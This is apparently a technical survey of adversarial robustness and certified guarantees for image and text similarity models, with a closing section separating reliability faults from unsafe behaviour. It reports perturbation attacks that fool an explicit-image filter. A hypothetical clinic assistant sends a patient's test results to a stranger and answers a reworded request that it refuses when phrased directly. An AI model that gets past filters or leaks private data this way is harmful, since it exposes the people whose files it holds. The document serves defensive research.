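Kettunen and colleagues applied averaging to LPIPS in *E-LPIPS* (2019). Before each comparison, their metric changes both pictures in the same random way. It shifts them by up to seven pixels, may mirror them or swap rows and columns, shuffles their colour channels, darkens each channel by a random amount and sometimes shrinks them. It then averages the LPIPS distances over many such changes, so a harmful pixel pattern that depends on its exact position loses much of its effect.

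An attacker can respond by searching for a pattern that works on average across the random changes. Researchers had already broken similar defences for image classifiers this way, so Kettunen and colleagues used the same kind of attack in their tests. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) cite this history as a reason to doubt that averaging can stop a determined attacker. Averaging is better suited to accidental changes than to deliberate attacks.

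A search system can also pass its best candidates to a reranker, a slower, more accurate model that sorts them again. Magomere and colleagues reranked the top 50 fact-checks for each claim. For all-distilroberta-v1, the loss from capital letters shrank from 35.4 points to 25.5, and for all-mpnet-base-v2, the loss from heavy typos shrank from 8.4 points to 4.7. Much of the loss remained, partly because a reranker can't recover a fact-check that the embedding model left out of the top 50.

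The reranker also introduces instability. NV-Embed-v2 alone lost only 0.5 points when claims contained a negation, but with the reranker it lost 7.6. A model that is already stable may therefore do better without a reranker.

### Changing the architecture

Some drift occurs because many image networks keep the result at only every second position to reduce computation. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Keeping every second value gives 0, 0, 0. If the picture moves by one pixel, the same step gives 1, 1, 1, although a person would see no difference. Engineers call this aliasing. If the network first averages each pixel with its neighbour, the result is 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 in both cases, so the shift has no effect.

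Ghildyal and Liu made this kind of repair to LPIPS in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), a year before their study of attacks. They reduced the number of positions the network skips and added blurring filters before the remaining skips. They wanted the metric to tolerate shifts too small for people to notice while still agreeing with people's judgments. A tokeniser that ignores case is the equivalent for text. Like the blurring filters, it handles only the kind of change it was built for.

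Changing a network's architecture doesn't by itself protect against a worst-case search. Croce and colleagues compared CLIP models built on transformers, which divide a picture into patches, with one built on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the picture. Without training against attacks, both kinds had a robust accuracy of about zero on NIGHTS. With it, ConvNeXt was slightly ahead of transformers of similar size on NIGHTS and slightly behind the best of them on BAPPS.

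### Training image models against the worst case

Adversarial training searches for the small input changes that cause the most error and trains the model to answer correctly on the altered inputs. Ghazanfari and colleagues used it to build R-LPIPS. At each training step, they searched for the small change to one candidate picture that most increased the metric's error, then adjusted the channel weights of LPIPS to reduce the error on the altered picture.

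On BAPPS, R-LPIPS improved only slightly on LPIPS under attack. Averaged over the six kinds of distortion, LPIPS scored 69.8% on unaltered pictures and 59.9% when the search could change one candidate by up to 8 levels. R-LPIPS scored 69.2% and 62.4%. The search was probably weak, because one that flipped every choice would have cut the LPIPS score to about 30%. When Croce and colleagues later ran a stronger search against the reference picture, with changes of only 4 levels, R-LPIPS was right in 7.0% of cases on BAPPS and 16.2% on NIGHTS.

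Croce and colleagues got much further by retraining the whole image encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into an embedding. They used an existing method, FARE, which minimises this quantity over the training pictures:

L(φ, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂²

- x is an unaltered training picture, and δ is a change to its pixels.
- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no colour value may change by more than ε, which was 4/255 (4 levels).
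- φ_orig is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the copy being trained.
- ‖…‖₂² is the squared straight-line distance between the two embeddings.
- "max" means that the search picks the allowed change that moves the embedding furthest from the original.

Suppose the original embedding is (3, 4) and the worst change to the picture moves the new encoder's embedding to (4, 2). The squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5. If training brings the embedding of the altered picture to (3.1, 3.8), the squared distance falls to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

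The allowed changes include leaving the picture unaltered, so the loss also keeps the unaltered picture's embedding close to its original position. If the embeddings of all allowed versions of a picture are within a distance r of that position, no allowed change can move the picture's new embedding by more than 2r. Training doesn't guarantee that the embeddings will stay within r for pictures the model hasn't seen.

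FARE needs no labels, captions or human judgments, so it also works for DINO, which has no text encoder. Croce and colleagues compared it with TeCoA, a method that trains CLIP to match altered pictures with the names of their classes. Both methods trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and went through it twice. The table shows accuracy on forced choices before and after a worst-case search with a limit of 4 levels. None of these models was tuned on human judgments.

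| Model | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, after search | BAPPS, unaltered | BAPPS, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| CLIP (ConvNeXt) | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

The NIGHTS results are a large improvement, and the improvement also held under a limit not used in training. When the search could make any change of Euclidean length up to 3, DINO with FARE was right in 73.2% of cases and CLIP with FARE in 66.1%.

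On BAPPS, the search still produced the wrong answer most of the time. Under the Euclidean limit, CLIP with FARE was right in 6.0% of cases. Close calls are a likely reason, since BAPPS includes triplets on which people disagreed. The results for each kind of distortion fit this explanation. When neural networks had distorted the pictures, a transformer version of CLIP with FARE was right in 86.7% of cases before the search and 36.1% after it. On the output of deblurring software, where the choice was harder, it was right in 65.0% of cases before the search and 7.9% after. Croce and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for example by comparing triplets with equal margins.

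### Filtering explicit images

Croce and colleagues then tested whether the robust models would help filter explicit pictures, a task where people have a reason to attack the model. They collected 500 neutral pictures, 500 explicit ones and 500 suggestive ones, with the suggestive class meant for uncertain cases. Their filter gives each new picture the class of the stored picture with the highest cosine similarity to it.

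The attack altered explicit pictures by up to 8 levels to bring their embeddings closer to those of 16 neutral pictures. The attacker knew the embedding model but not the 1,500 stored pictures. The table shows how many explicit pictures the filter still classed as explicit.

| Model | Unaltered | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6% | 35.2% |
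| LipSim (most robust version) | 65.8% | 26.2% |
| DINO with FARE | 84.4% | 67.1% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% |

CLIP with FARE caught as many unaltered explicit pictures as ordinary CLIP and far more altered ones, though 18.6% of the altered ones still passed as neutral. The filter was easier to fool in the other direction. When neutral pictures were altered to resemble explicit ones, it classed only 50.6% of them as neutral and 34.2% as explicit, so an attacker could get harmless pictures blocked.

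Adding a robust model to an existing filter may be more practical than replacing it. Croce and colleagues used LAION's filter alongside a robust model, CLIP with FARE, and rejected a picture if either classed it as unsafe. The pair caught 91.0% of the altered unsafe pictures, compared with 28.2% for LAION's filter alone, but the share of unaltered safe pictures wrongly rejected rose from 1.8% to 10.4%. If an attacker also has LAION's classifier, the pair can be relied on to catch little more than the 82.8% that the robust model caught by itself.

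### When robustness costs accuracy

Researchers usually find that training a model to resist attacks makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. In the forced-choice tests, however, FARE and TeCoA made every CLIP model that Croce and colleagues tested more accurate on unaltered pictures. The gain on NIGHTS was about 3 to 7 points for the models in the table and their transformer counterparts. The same trained models lost accuracy on other tasks. All the figures below are for unaltered pictures and the ConvNeXt version of CLIP.

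| Task | Original CLIP | With FARE | With TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the class of ImageNet photographs | 71.8 | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| Classifying pictures from 13 other collections (average) | 71.6 | 60.2 | 56.2 |
| Finding other photographs of a Paris landmark | 74.6 | 64.1 | 58.8 |
| Finding other photographs of an Oxford landmark | 44.7 | 42.2 | 34.1 |

Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a model ignore faint patterns in the pixels and rely more on shape, as people do. The judgments in NIGHTS concern pose, shape and layout, so relying more on shape would help there. But to tell two similar dog breeds or buildings apart, a model may need some of the fine detail it learned to ignore. The explanation is plausible, but Croce and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and leave the difference between the tasks for future work.

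The gain on NIGHTS also largely disappears if developers tune the models on human choices. After that tuning, the FARE version of ConvNeXt was about as accurate on unaltered pictures as the original (95.3% versus 95.4%) but far more robust, with a robust accuracy of 85.6% versus 0.0%.

Tuning on NIGHTS reduced accuracy on the landmark tasks and lowered the FARE model's detection rate for unaltered explicit pictures from 92.2% to 85.0%. A team that chooses a robust model by its forced-choice accuracy could therefore pick the wrong one for a filter or a search engine. TeCoA beat FARE on NIGHTS but detected fewer of the unaltered explicit pictures (79.0%), probably because FARE stays closer to the original embeddings.

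### Retraining text models

The FARE objective also works for text if the search edits characters instead of pixels. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied it to CLIP's text encoder. Their method, LEAF, looks for a harmful one-character edit in two steps. It tries a space at 50 random positions in a sentence and keeps the position that moves the embedding most. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the embedding most. The search took 3.2 seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough search that produced almost the same robustness.

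They tested the encoder on sorting news items by topic, using a search to find the most harmful one-character edit to each item. Accuracy on the edited items rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on random one-character edits, without a search, gave about half of this improvement. This simpler training requires very few resources, so a team that expects ordinary typos but no attackers could reasonably start with it.

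For the fact-checking system, Magomere and colleagues tried two kinds of retraining. Fine-tuning used 1,195 claims that people had matched with fact-checks. Distillation needs no such matches. It trains a copy of the model, the student, to give both a claim s and its edited version t the embedding that the original model M gives s:

loss = average of [ (M(s) − student(s))² + (M(s) − student(t))² ]

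This is close to FARE, except that the edits come from GPT-4o instead of a worst-case search. Magomere and colleagues generated 11,593 pairs and expanded them to 70,954 by also pairing different edits of the same claim. The table shows retrieval scores for all-mpnet-base-v2, first for the unedited claims and then for the edited ones.

| Remedy | Typos | Negation | Names replaced | Nigerian Pidgin |
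|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 → 68 | 78 → 74 | 76 → 66 | 74 → 65 |
| Rewriting by GPT-4o | 77 → 78 | 80 → 79 | 76 → 75 | 74 → 73 |
| Distillation | 83 → 73 | 84 → 81 | 83 → 77 | 81 → 80 |
| Fine-tuning | 90 → 77 | 90 → 85 | 89 → 80 | 88 → 80 |
| Fine-tuning and rewriting | 89 → 89 | 85 → 87 | 89 → 87 | 88 → 86 |

Fine-tuning improved retrieval more than any other single remedy, but it widened the gap in scores between unedited claims and claims with typos from 8 points to 13. Distillation nearly closed the gap for Nigerian Pidgin but not for typos. Only rewriting made the gap small for every kind of edit, and combining it with fine-tuning gave both high scores and small gaps. The test had at most 202 claims, so differences of a point or two mean little.

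Magomere and colleagues also tried the remedies on 721 new, unedited claims from a different source. The score rose from 52.5 to 53.9 with distillation, 58.0 with rewriting, 59.8 with fine-tuning, and 62.1 with fine-tuning and rewriting together. NV-Embed-v2, a larger model, reached 64.0 with no remedy. Switching to a larger model is therefore a serious alternative for an operator who can accept slower searches and more storage.

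### Overcorrection

Magomere and colleagues included negated claims in their distillation pairs, which trained the model to give a claim and its denial the same embedding. This suits fact-checking, but in a hospital system that compares treatment plans, the same training could make the model miss a dangerous change. The scores in the table wouldn't show this problem, because the test included only edits that the model should ignore.

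A model can also learn to ignore edits that change meaning if its training includes only edits meant to be harmless. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) showed this in *Balanced Adversarial Training* with two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which judged pairs of sentences. In one test, the models decided whether two questions were duplicates. BERT correctly matched "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with a rewording. It rejected the match when "digitized" replaced "digital", but still called the questions duplicates, with 97.6% confidence, when "sameness" replaced "difference".

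Chen and colleagues then trained the models with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms during training. Their fullest results are for a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The columns in the table show how often a search found synonym swaps that wrongly changed BERT's answer, and how often it found an antonym swap that wrongly left the answer unchanged.

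| Training | Synonyms changed the answer | Antonym ignored | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 84.0% |
| A2T (standard adversarial training) | 21.7% | 56.5% | 84.4% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 83.8% |
| Balanced training | 25.7% | 34.3% | 84.7% |

SAFER made the model much more stable against synonyms but more likely to miss an antonym. The effect was larger for RoBERTa, where the share of ignored antonyms rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed for BERT, so it did not reveal the problem. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since A2T reduced errors from synonyms by about 15 points without increasing the share of ignored antonyms, although Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs for A2T.

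Part of SAFER's problem may be its synonym list, which came from words with similar embeddings. Such embeddings often place opposites close together, so some of the "synonyms" may have changed the meaning. Chen and colleagues explain the problem more broadly: a model trained to ignore all edits within a certain distance will ignore some that matter, because an edit that changes the meaning can be smaller than a harmless one.

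This problem affects images less because people can't see most changes of 4 levels per colour value. In text, a single character can change the meaning, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues barred edits that create a new English word, such as turning "cat" into "car". Without this rule, their text encoder became so much less precise that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, whereas the loss was small with the rule. But the rule wouldn't stop an edit from turning "14 Mill Lane" into "15 Mill Lane", since no new word appears, so the shop would also need to exclude house numbers from the edits.

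Balanced training, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, also shows the model edits that it must not ignore. One version adds this penalty to the normal training loss:

penalty = α d(x, harmless edit) + β max(0, m − d(x, meaning-changing edit))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of the two texts, and α and β weight the two parts. The first part pulls the harmless edit towards the original x. The second pushes the meaning-changing edit away until it is at least m from x. With α, β and m all equal to 1, a harmless edit at a distance of 0.1 and a meaning-changing one at 0.3 give a penalty of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, most of it because the meaning-changing edit is too close to the original.

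The table's figures for balanced training come from a closely related version that compares the two distances directly. This version reduced both kinds of error, but synonyms still changed the answer more than twice as often as with SAFER. A shop whose main problem is duplicate accounts might accept more ignored differences to get steadier scores, but a hospital should not.

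## Proving that a judgment cannot flip

A model that withstands one worst-case search may still fail against a better one. Ghazanfari and colleagues ran two searches on their own metric, LipSim. Both could change each colour value of the reference image by up to 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, or nearly 8 levels out of 255. LipSim's forced choices on NIGHTS were right in 75.3% of cases after ordinary projected gradient descent, but in 15.2% after the version that adjusts its step size.

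A proof can establish that no change up to a stated size will flip a model's choice. Certified accuracy is the share of choices that are correct and have such a proof. True robust accuracy is at least this high, because a choice may be stable without having a proof, and at most the figure found by searching for changes that flip choices, because a search may miss some.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe a long history of defences that withstood the attacks known at the time and then failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. Checking a finished network completely is rarely practical because the problem is NP-complete for common designs, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. Building a network whose output can't change quickly takes less computation.

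### Limiting how far an embedding can move

An embedding model f is L-Lipschitz if, for every picture x and every change δ,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖

If L is 1, the embedding never moves further than the input did. All lengths here are Euclidean.

Most ordinary networks have a finite L, but nobody knows its value. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives an upper bound on L, but it is usually too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is 2²⁰, or about a million, and any safe radius shrinks by that factor. The attention layers in transformers, which weigh each part of the input against the others, have no finite L. DreamSim consists of transformers, so this method can't certify it.

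Developers can also lower L during training. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) adds random noise to the training pictures and penalises the network whenever an embedding moves too far. If the limit L holds, a safe distance of ε between embeddings gives a safe radius of ε/L around the picture. But a penalty on sampled noise doesn't prove that the limit holds everywhere, so a strict certificate needs layers that can't exceed it.

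### Two proofs for cosine similarity

LipSim's proofs assume that f is 1-Lipschitz and that every embedding has length 1. The cosine similarity of two pictures is then the dot product of their embeddings, and the cosine distance is 1 minus this dot product.

Suppose someone changes picture x by δ and leaves picture y alone. The 1 cancels out, so the distance between the pictures changes by

|(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(y)|

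A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The first vector has length at most ‖δ‖ because f is 1-Lipschitz, and the second, f(y), has length 1. The cosine distance therefore changes by at most ‖δ‖.

This guarantees that small enough changes cannot flip a threshold decision. If two pictures score 0.96 and the threshold is 0.90, a change of length less than 0.06 to one picture cannot flip the match. If an attacker can alter both pictures, the guarantee holds as long as the lengths of the two changes add up to less than 0.06.

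The guarantee is stronger for copies. Two unit-length embeddings that lie a distance r apart have a cosine distance of r²/2, so under LipSim, a copy altered by a change of length 1 can't be more than 0.5 from its original. Under DreamSim, the average distance after an attack of that size was about 0.6. When Ghazanfari and colleagues ran the same attack on LipSim, the distances stayed close to zero.

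In a forced choice, let a be the candidate that the model prefers and b its rival. The margin M is the difference between their similarity scores:

M = f(x) · f(a) − f(x) · f(b) = f(x) · (f(a) − f(b))

Changing the reference x by δ changes the margin by

(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · (f(a) − f(b))

By the same inequality, the margin can't shrink by more than ‖δ‖ × ‖f(a) − f(b)‖. The choice is therefore safe against every change shorter than

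R = M / ‖f(a) − f(b)‖

Suppose the candidates score 0.80 and 0.74, and their embeddings are 0.5 apart. The margin is 0.06, so the certified radius for changes to the reference is 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12. Applying the first result to each score separately would give only 0.03, because it allows one score to fall by ‖δ‖ while the other rises by ‖δ‖. With embeddings this close, the gap between the scores can shrink by at most 0.5‖δ‖. If the attacker alters one of the candidates instead, only that candidate's score moves, and the certified radius is the margin itself, 0.06.

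A radius of 0.12 is small. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image, alters each value by 0.12 / 388, or about 0.08 of one level. The same radius also allows a change of one full level in about 930 of the values, or of 30 levels in a single value.

### Training LipSim

LipSim's layers keep the 1-Lipschitz limit whatever weights the training produces. For a single number x, with weight w and offset b, such a layer computes

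x − (2/w) × max(0, wx + b)

Where wx + b is negative, the result is x, so the slope is 1. Everywhere else the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. The output therefore never changes faster than the input, however large w is. LipSim stacks 27 layers that apply the same idea to whole pictures.

The embeddings must also have a length of 1. Shortening a longer vector to that length doesn't magnify small movements, but stretching a vector from 0.1 to 1 could magnify them tenfold. LipSim therefore adds the same vector to every embedding to lengthen it. It gives no answer if the result is still shorter than 1, which never happened on NIGHTS.

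Ghazanfari and colleagues first trained the network to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings of ImageNet photographs. They included copies with altered brightness, contrast and colour so that the network would rely less on colour. They then tuned it on the human choices in NIGHTS, as Fu and colleagues had done with DreamSim. Fu and colleagues had used a training margin of 0.05, but Ghazanfari and colleagues used 0.2 to 0.5 because a wider margin gives a larger radius. The table shows accuracy on NIGHTS.

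| Model | Unaltered | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | no certificate | no certificate | no certificate |
| LipSim, training margin 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| LipSim, training margin 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| LipSim, training margin 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

With its guarantee, LipSim is 11 to 13 points less accurate than DreamSim on unaltered pictures and makes about four times as many wrong choices. The gap was similar when Ghazanfari and colleagues sorted photographs into ten classes by finding the most similar labelled ones. LipSim was right 85.3% of the time and DreamSim 99.0%. Raising LipSim's training margin from 0.2 to 0.5 roughly doubles its certified accuracy at the largest radius and lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures by under 3 points, so the wider margin is the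 better choice for anyone who needs the guarantee.

On BAPPS, which includes triplets on which people disagreed, the version with a margin of 0.5 scored 74.3% on unaltered pictures, but its certified accuracy was 31.2% at the smallest radius and 6.8% at the largest. A narrow margin gives a small certified radius, however well the network is built.

Searches found far fewer flips than the certificates allow for. The version trained with a margin of 0.2 was still right in 79.8% of cases after a search with changes of length 1, and in 61.8% at length 3. The gap arises because the proof covers the worst case, in which a change moves the embedding as far as the limit permits and in exactly the direction that favours the rival. A real change may move it less far and in a different direction.

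Croce and colleagues found that adversarially trained CLIP and DINO models do better than LipSim on both unaltered and attacked pictures. Those models have no certificate, but an operator who wants the fewest errors in practice would probably still choose one of them. LipSim makes sense where somebody has to show that a particular decision could not have flipped.

A certificate for a single decision proves that the decision is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a model can be confidently wrong, in which case it provably stays wrong throughout the certified radius.

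### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for an existing embedding model h, including a transformer. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, embeds each copy and averages the embeddings:

g(x) = average of h(x + z)

Here z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value. If two pictures differ only slightly, their noisy copies are almost the same collection, so the averages must be close. For embeddings of length 1, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, prove that g is L-Lipschitz with

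L = √(2/π) / σ ≈ 0.8 / σ

More noise lowers L and enlarges the radius, but it also obscures the picture. Raising σ from 0.1 to 1 lowers L from about 8 to about 0.8, but the noise is then as large as the whole range from black to white. The guarantee applies to the averaged model g, which may be less accurate than h.

Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, apply smoothing to image search, using photographs of products. A search succeeds if the nearest stored photograph shows the right product. Let D be the distance from the query to the nearest photograph of a wrong product, minus the distance to the nearest photograph of the right one. If the query's embedding moves by less than D/2, the wrong photograph can't overtake the right one. For embeddings of length 1, this gives a certified radius of

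r = 2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + D/8)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. The guarantee covers the product and not the photograph, so the top result may change to another picture of the same item.

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so the system estimates it from a sample and reduces D by a safety allowance. Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and embeddings of 128 numbers, which makes the allowance about 0.07. If the measured D is 0.47, the system uses 0.40, and with σ = 1 the radius is about 0.25. With only 10,000 copies, the allowance is about 0.22 and the radius falls to 0.16.

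Processing the 100,000 copies of each picture took about three minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, preparing a collection of 10,000 pictures would take three weeks, and every new query would take another three minutes. About 4% of the correctly retrieved pictures got no certificate because the allowance was at least as large as the gap. With 10,000 copies per picture, the share was 14%.

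These certificates can also overstate the radius. Wu and colleagues capped the chance of this at 1% per picture. Lowering the cap had little effect on their results, so an operator can use a stricter limit.

Pautov and colleagues certified a simpler task, in which the model assigns a picture to the nearest of a few class averages, c₁, c₂ and so on. If c₁ is the nearest and c₂ the next, the averaged embedding g(x) lies at this distance from the boundary between them:

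γ = (‖c₂ − g(x)‖² − ‖c₁ − g(x)‖²) / (2 ‖c₂ − c₁‖)

The certified radius is γ/L. The theorem as printed squares the distance in the denominator, but its proof leads to the version above. For class averages 0.5 apart, the printed formula would double the claimed radius. If c₁ and c₂ have length 1, γ equals the margin divided by the distance between them, which is the same as LipSim's formula.

Certifying a picture took about 0.04 seconds with noisy copies drawn 1,000 at a time and 4.7 seconds with 100,000 at a time, using a much smaller network than RetrievalGuard's. With the usual settings and five classes, the chance of an error was about 0.6%. The method gave no answer for 1.2% to 3.8% of pictures, depending on the data and settings.

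Smoothing can also certify a match between perceptual hashes, the short codes that platforms use to find known images. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) takes a vote over noisy copies of the new picture. If at least a share p of the votes are for a match, no change to the picture within a radius of σ Φ⁻¹(p) can flip the decision, again with a small chance of error. With σ = 0.25, a 90% vote gives a radius of 0.32 and a 99% vote gives 0.58. The proof assumes that the attacker can change the new picture but not the stored one, which is realistic for a platform that keeps its own database.

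### Everyday changes outside the radius

All these certificates cover only changes that are small when measured pixel by pixel, but many harmless edits are large by that measure. Raising every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by one level is a change of length 1.5, more than three times the largest radius in the LipSim table. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is a change of length about 15 if neighbouring values typically differ by 10 levels.

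Rotations and crops change the pixels even more. A model may handle all of these edits well, but the certificate does not cover them, so the operator still has to test them. For example, a copy-detection system with a certified radius of 0.42 is proven to withstand faint, carefully chosen pixel patterns, but the proof does not apply when a user trims the image's border.

### Certificates for text

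A certificate for text usually covers a list of allowed edits, since it can't use a pixel radius. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes one for comparing a query with stored documents. The operator lists harmless rewordings of the query, embeds each one and records R, the furthest that any of them moves the query's embedding. The inequality behind LipSim's first result implies that no listed rewording can change any document's score by more than R. If a document's score is further than R from the threshold, none of these rewordings can flip the judgment.

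One number covers millions of documents, so there is no need to rescore them all for every rewording. But the proof holds only for the listed rewordings, and it assumes that they are harmless.

R is also large for ordinary paraphrases. A paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the original moves the embedding by √(2 − 2 × 0.90), or about 0.45. With a threshold of 0.50, the certificate would cover only documents that score above 0.95 or below 0.05.

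A trial on 209 short questions confirms the problem. GPT-5 wrote 25 harmless rewordings and 15 meaning-changing edits of each question, and three language models checked them. Paraphrasing changed the top ten search results in 81% to 85% of cases, and R predicted these changes poorly. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, every meaning-changing edit moved the embedding further than every harmless rewording for 30% of the questions. With all-mpnet-base-v2, this was true for 20%.

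The result depended on which edits were on the list. When the harmless edits changed only capitals, spacing and punctuation, the OpenAI model separated them from swapped names for 97% of the questions and from negations for 87%. It separated full paraphrases from edits that changed a detail, such as a date, for 45%. This breakdown came after the main result, so it needs a fresh test. It suggests that a certificate is realistic for surface changes but not for free rewording.

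Older text certificates cover word replacements in classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) calculates limits on the model's output that hold for every combination of allowed replacements. *SAFER* (2020) averages the model's answers over random synonym swaps, though its training method made BERT more likely to miss antonyms. *Text-CRS* (2023) also uses random swaps but makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones.

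*CluCERT* (2025) starts from a count that needs no list of synonyms. Suppose a model judges many versions of a 20-word text, each based on 5 randomly chosen words, and the majority vote decides the verdict. If an attacker replaces one word, 75% of the versions don't contain it, so their votes stay the same. A verdict with 80% of the votes therefore keeps at least 55% and can't flip. With two replaced words, only 55% of the versions are unaffected, so the verdict is no longer guaranteed. The count would work equally well for a same/different decision. CluCERT then extends the guarantee by assuming that certain events are independent, so the reliability of its final figures depends on that assumption.

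Neither approach suits an LLM judge well. Its attention layers rule out a simple Lipschitz bound, and smoothing with as many samples as RetrievalGuard uses would take 100,000 calls for each pair of texts.

A certificate for text can also guarantee that a judgment stays the same when it should change. If the list of allowed synonyms includes "sameness" for "difference", a certified duplicate detector is guaranteed to miss that reversal. The count behind CluCERT has the same drawback, because it allows any word to replace any other, including "unsafe" for "safe".

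## Telling a reliability fault from unsafe behaviour

Whether a judgment is stable is a separate question from whether it leads to harm. A duplicate detector is stable if its output provably stays the same when "unsafe" is swapped for "safe", but a hospital that relied on it could hurt someone. A clinic with two AI programs shows the difference.

A clinic's matching software compares each new registration with the stored files and opens a new file if no score reaches 0.90. A receptionist types "Danial Okafor" instead of "Daniel Okafor", which lowers the best score from 0.94 to 0.88, so the software opens a second file for Mr Okafor. This is a reliability fault because a typing error changed the similarity judgment even though the patient was the same.

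The clinic also has an assistant that answers questions about the files. A stranger gives it Mr Okafor's name and asks for his blood test results, and the assistant sends them. This is unsafe behaviour, meaning an output or action that harms someone or exposes them to harm. A stability test would not detect the problem, because the assistant sends the results however the stranger words the request.

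### Four cases

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The software finds Mr Okafor's file despite a typo. | The assistant sends his results to anyone who asks, in any wording. |
| Unstable | A typo splits his file, and a clerk joins the halves before anyone needs them. | The assistant refuses "Send me his test results" but answers "What did his tests show?" |

A system can be reliable or unreliable, and safe or unsafe, in any combination, so neither property implies the other. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argues the same about engineered systems in a column for Communications of the ACM. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but it is safe to fire only in the desert. A chemical plant can make its product very reliably while polluting the area around it.

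This claim is weaker than it may seem. In *Relationship of reliability and safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant quotes Leveson's book: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Another replies that if the statement is about all possible systems, a single counterexample is enough to prove it. The four cases therefore do not show how often unstable judgments lead to harm in practice, which probably differs a great deal between a hospital and a photo album.

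The assistant that is both unstable and harmful is the easiest to fix badly, because training it to treat the two requests alike may make it refuse both or answer both. Either result reduces the flip rate to zero.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure that makes this easy to see. They tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, then

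outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Suppose success means refusing the stranger. An assistant that refuses 90% of the time scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, while one that never refuses scores (0 − 1)² = 1, the highest possible value, despite giving away ten times as many files. The formula works as intended, since Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure repeatability separately from success. But anyone who used the score to pick the safer assistant would choose the less safe one.

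### Sorting a finding

A tester who has found a problem can sort it with three questions:

- Did the judgment change although nothing relevant had changed? If so, it is a reliability fault.
- Did the result harm someone, or would it if the system were used as planned? If so, it is a safety problem, even if the system gives the same result every time.
- Did somebody choose the input in order to get this result? If so, it is also a security problem.

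The answer to all three questions can be "yes" for the same finding. If a relevant part of the input changes but the judgment stays the same, as when a model ignores an added "not", the judgment is stable but wrong.

The main reason to ask the questions separately is that the answers call for different work.

| | Reliability fault | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| How to test for it | make a harmless change and compare the judgments | make requests that the system should refuse and see what it does |
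| What to report | drift and flip rate | number of violations and how serious each one is |
| What may fix it | cleaner input, retraining, a different threshold | identity checks, limits on which files the assistant can open |

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count both technical faults and unsafe behaviour, such as privacy breaches and unauthorised actions, as reliability failures, but they recommend different remedies for the two. For failures of a technical component, such as a wrong prediction, they suggest validation and monitoring for data drift. For an agent that oversteps its authority, they suggest giving it as few permissions as possible, adding independent checks that it can't waive, and having a way to shut it down.

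A flip rate also leaves out severity. A rate of 2% might mean that 2% of patients get a second copy of a leaflet, or that doctors open an incomplete file for 2% of patients. Rabanser and colleagues score severity explicitly when an agent breaks a rule, with 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one:

safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

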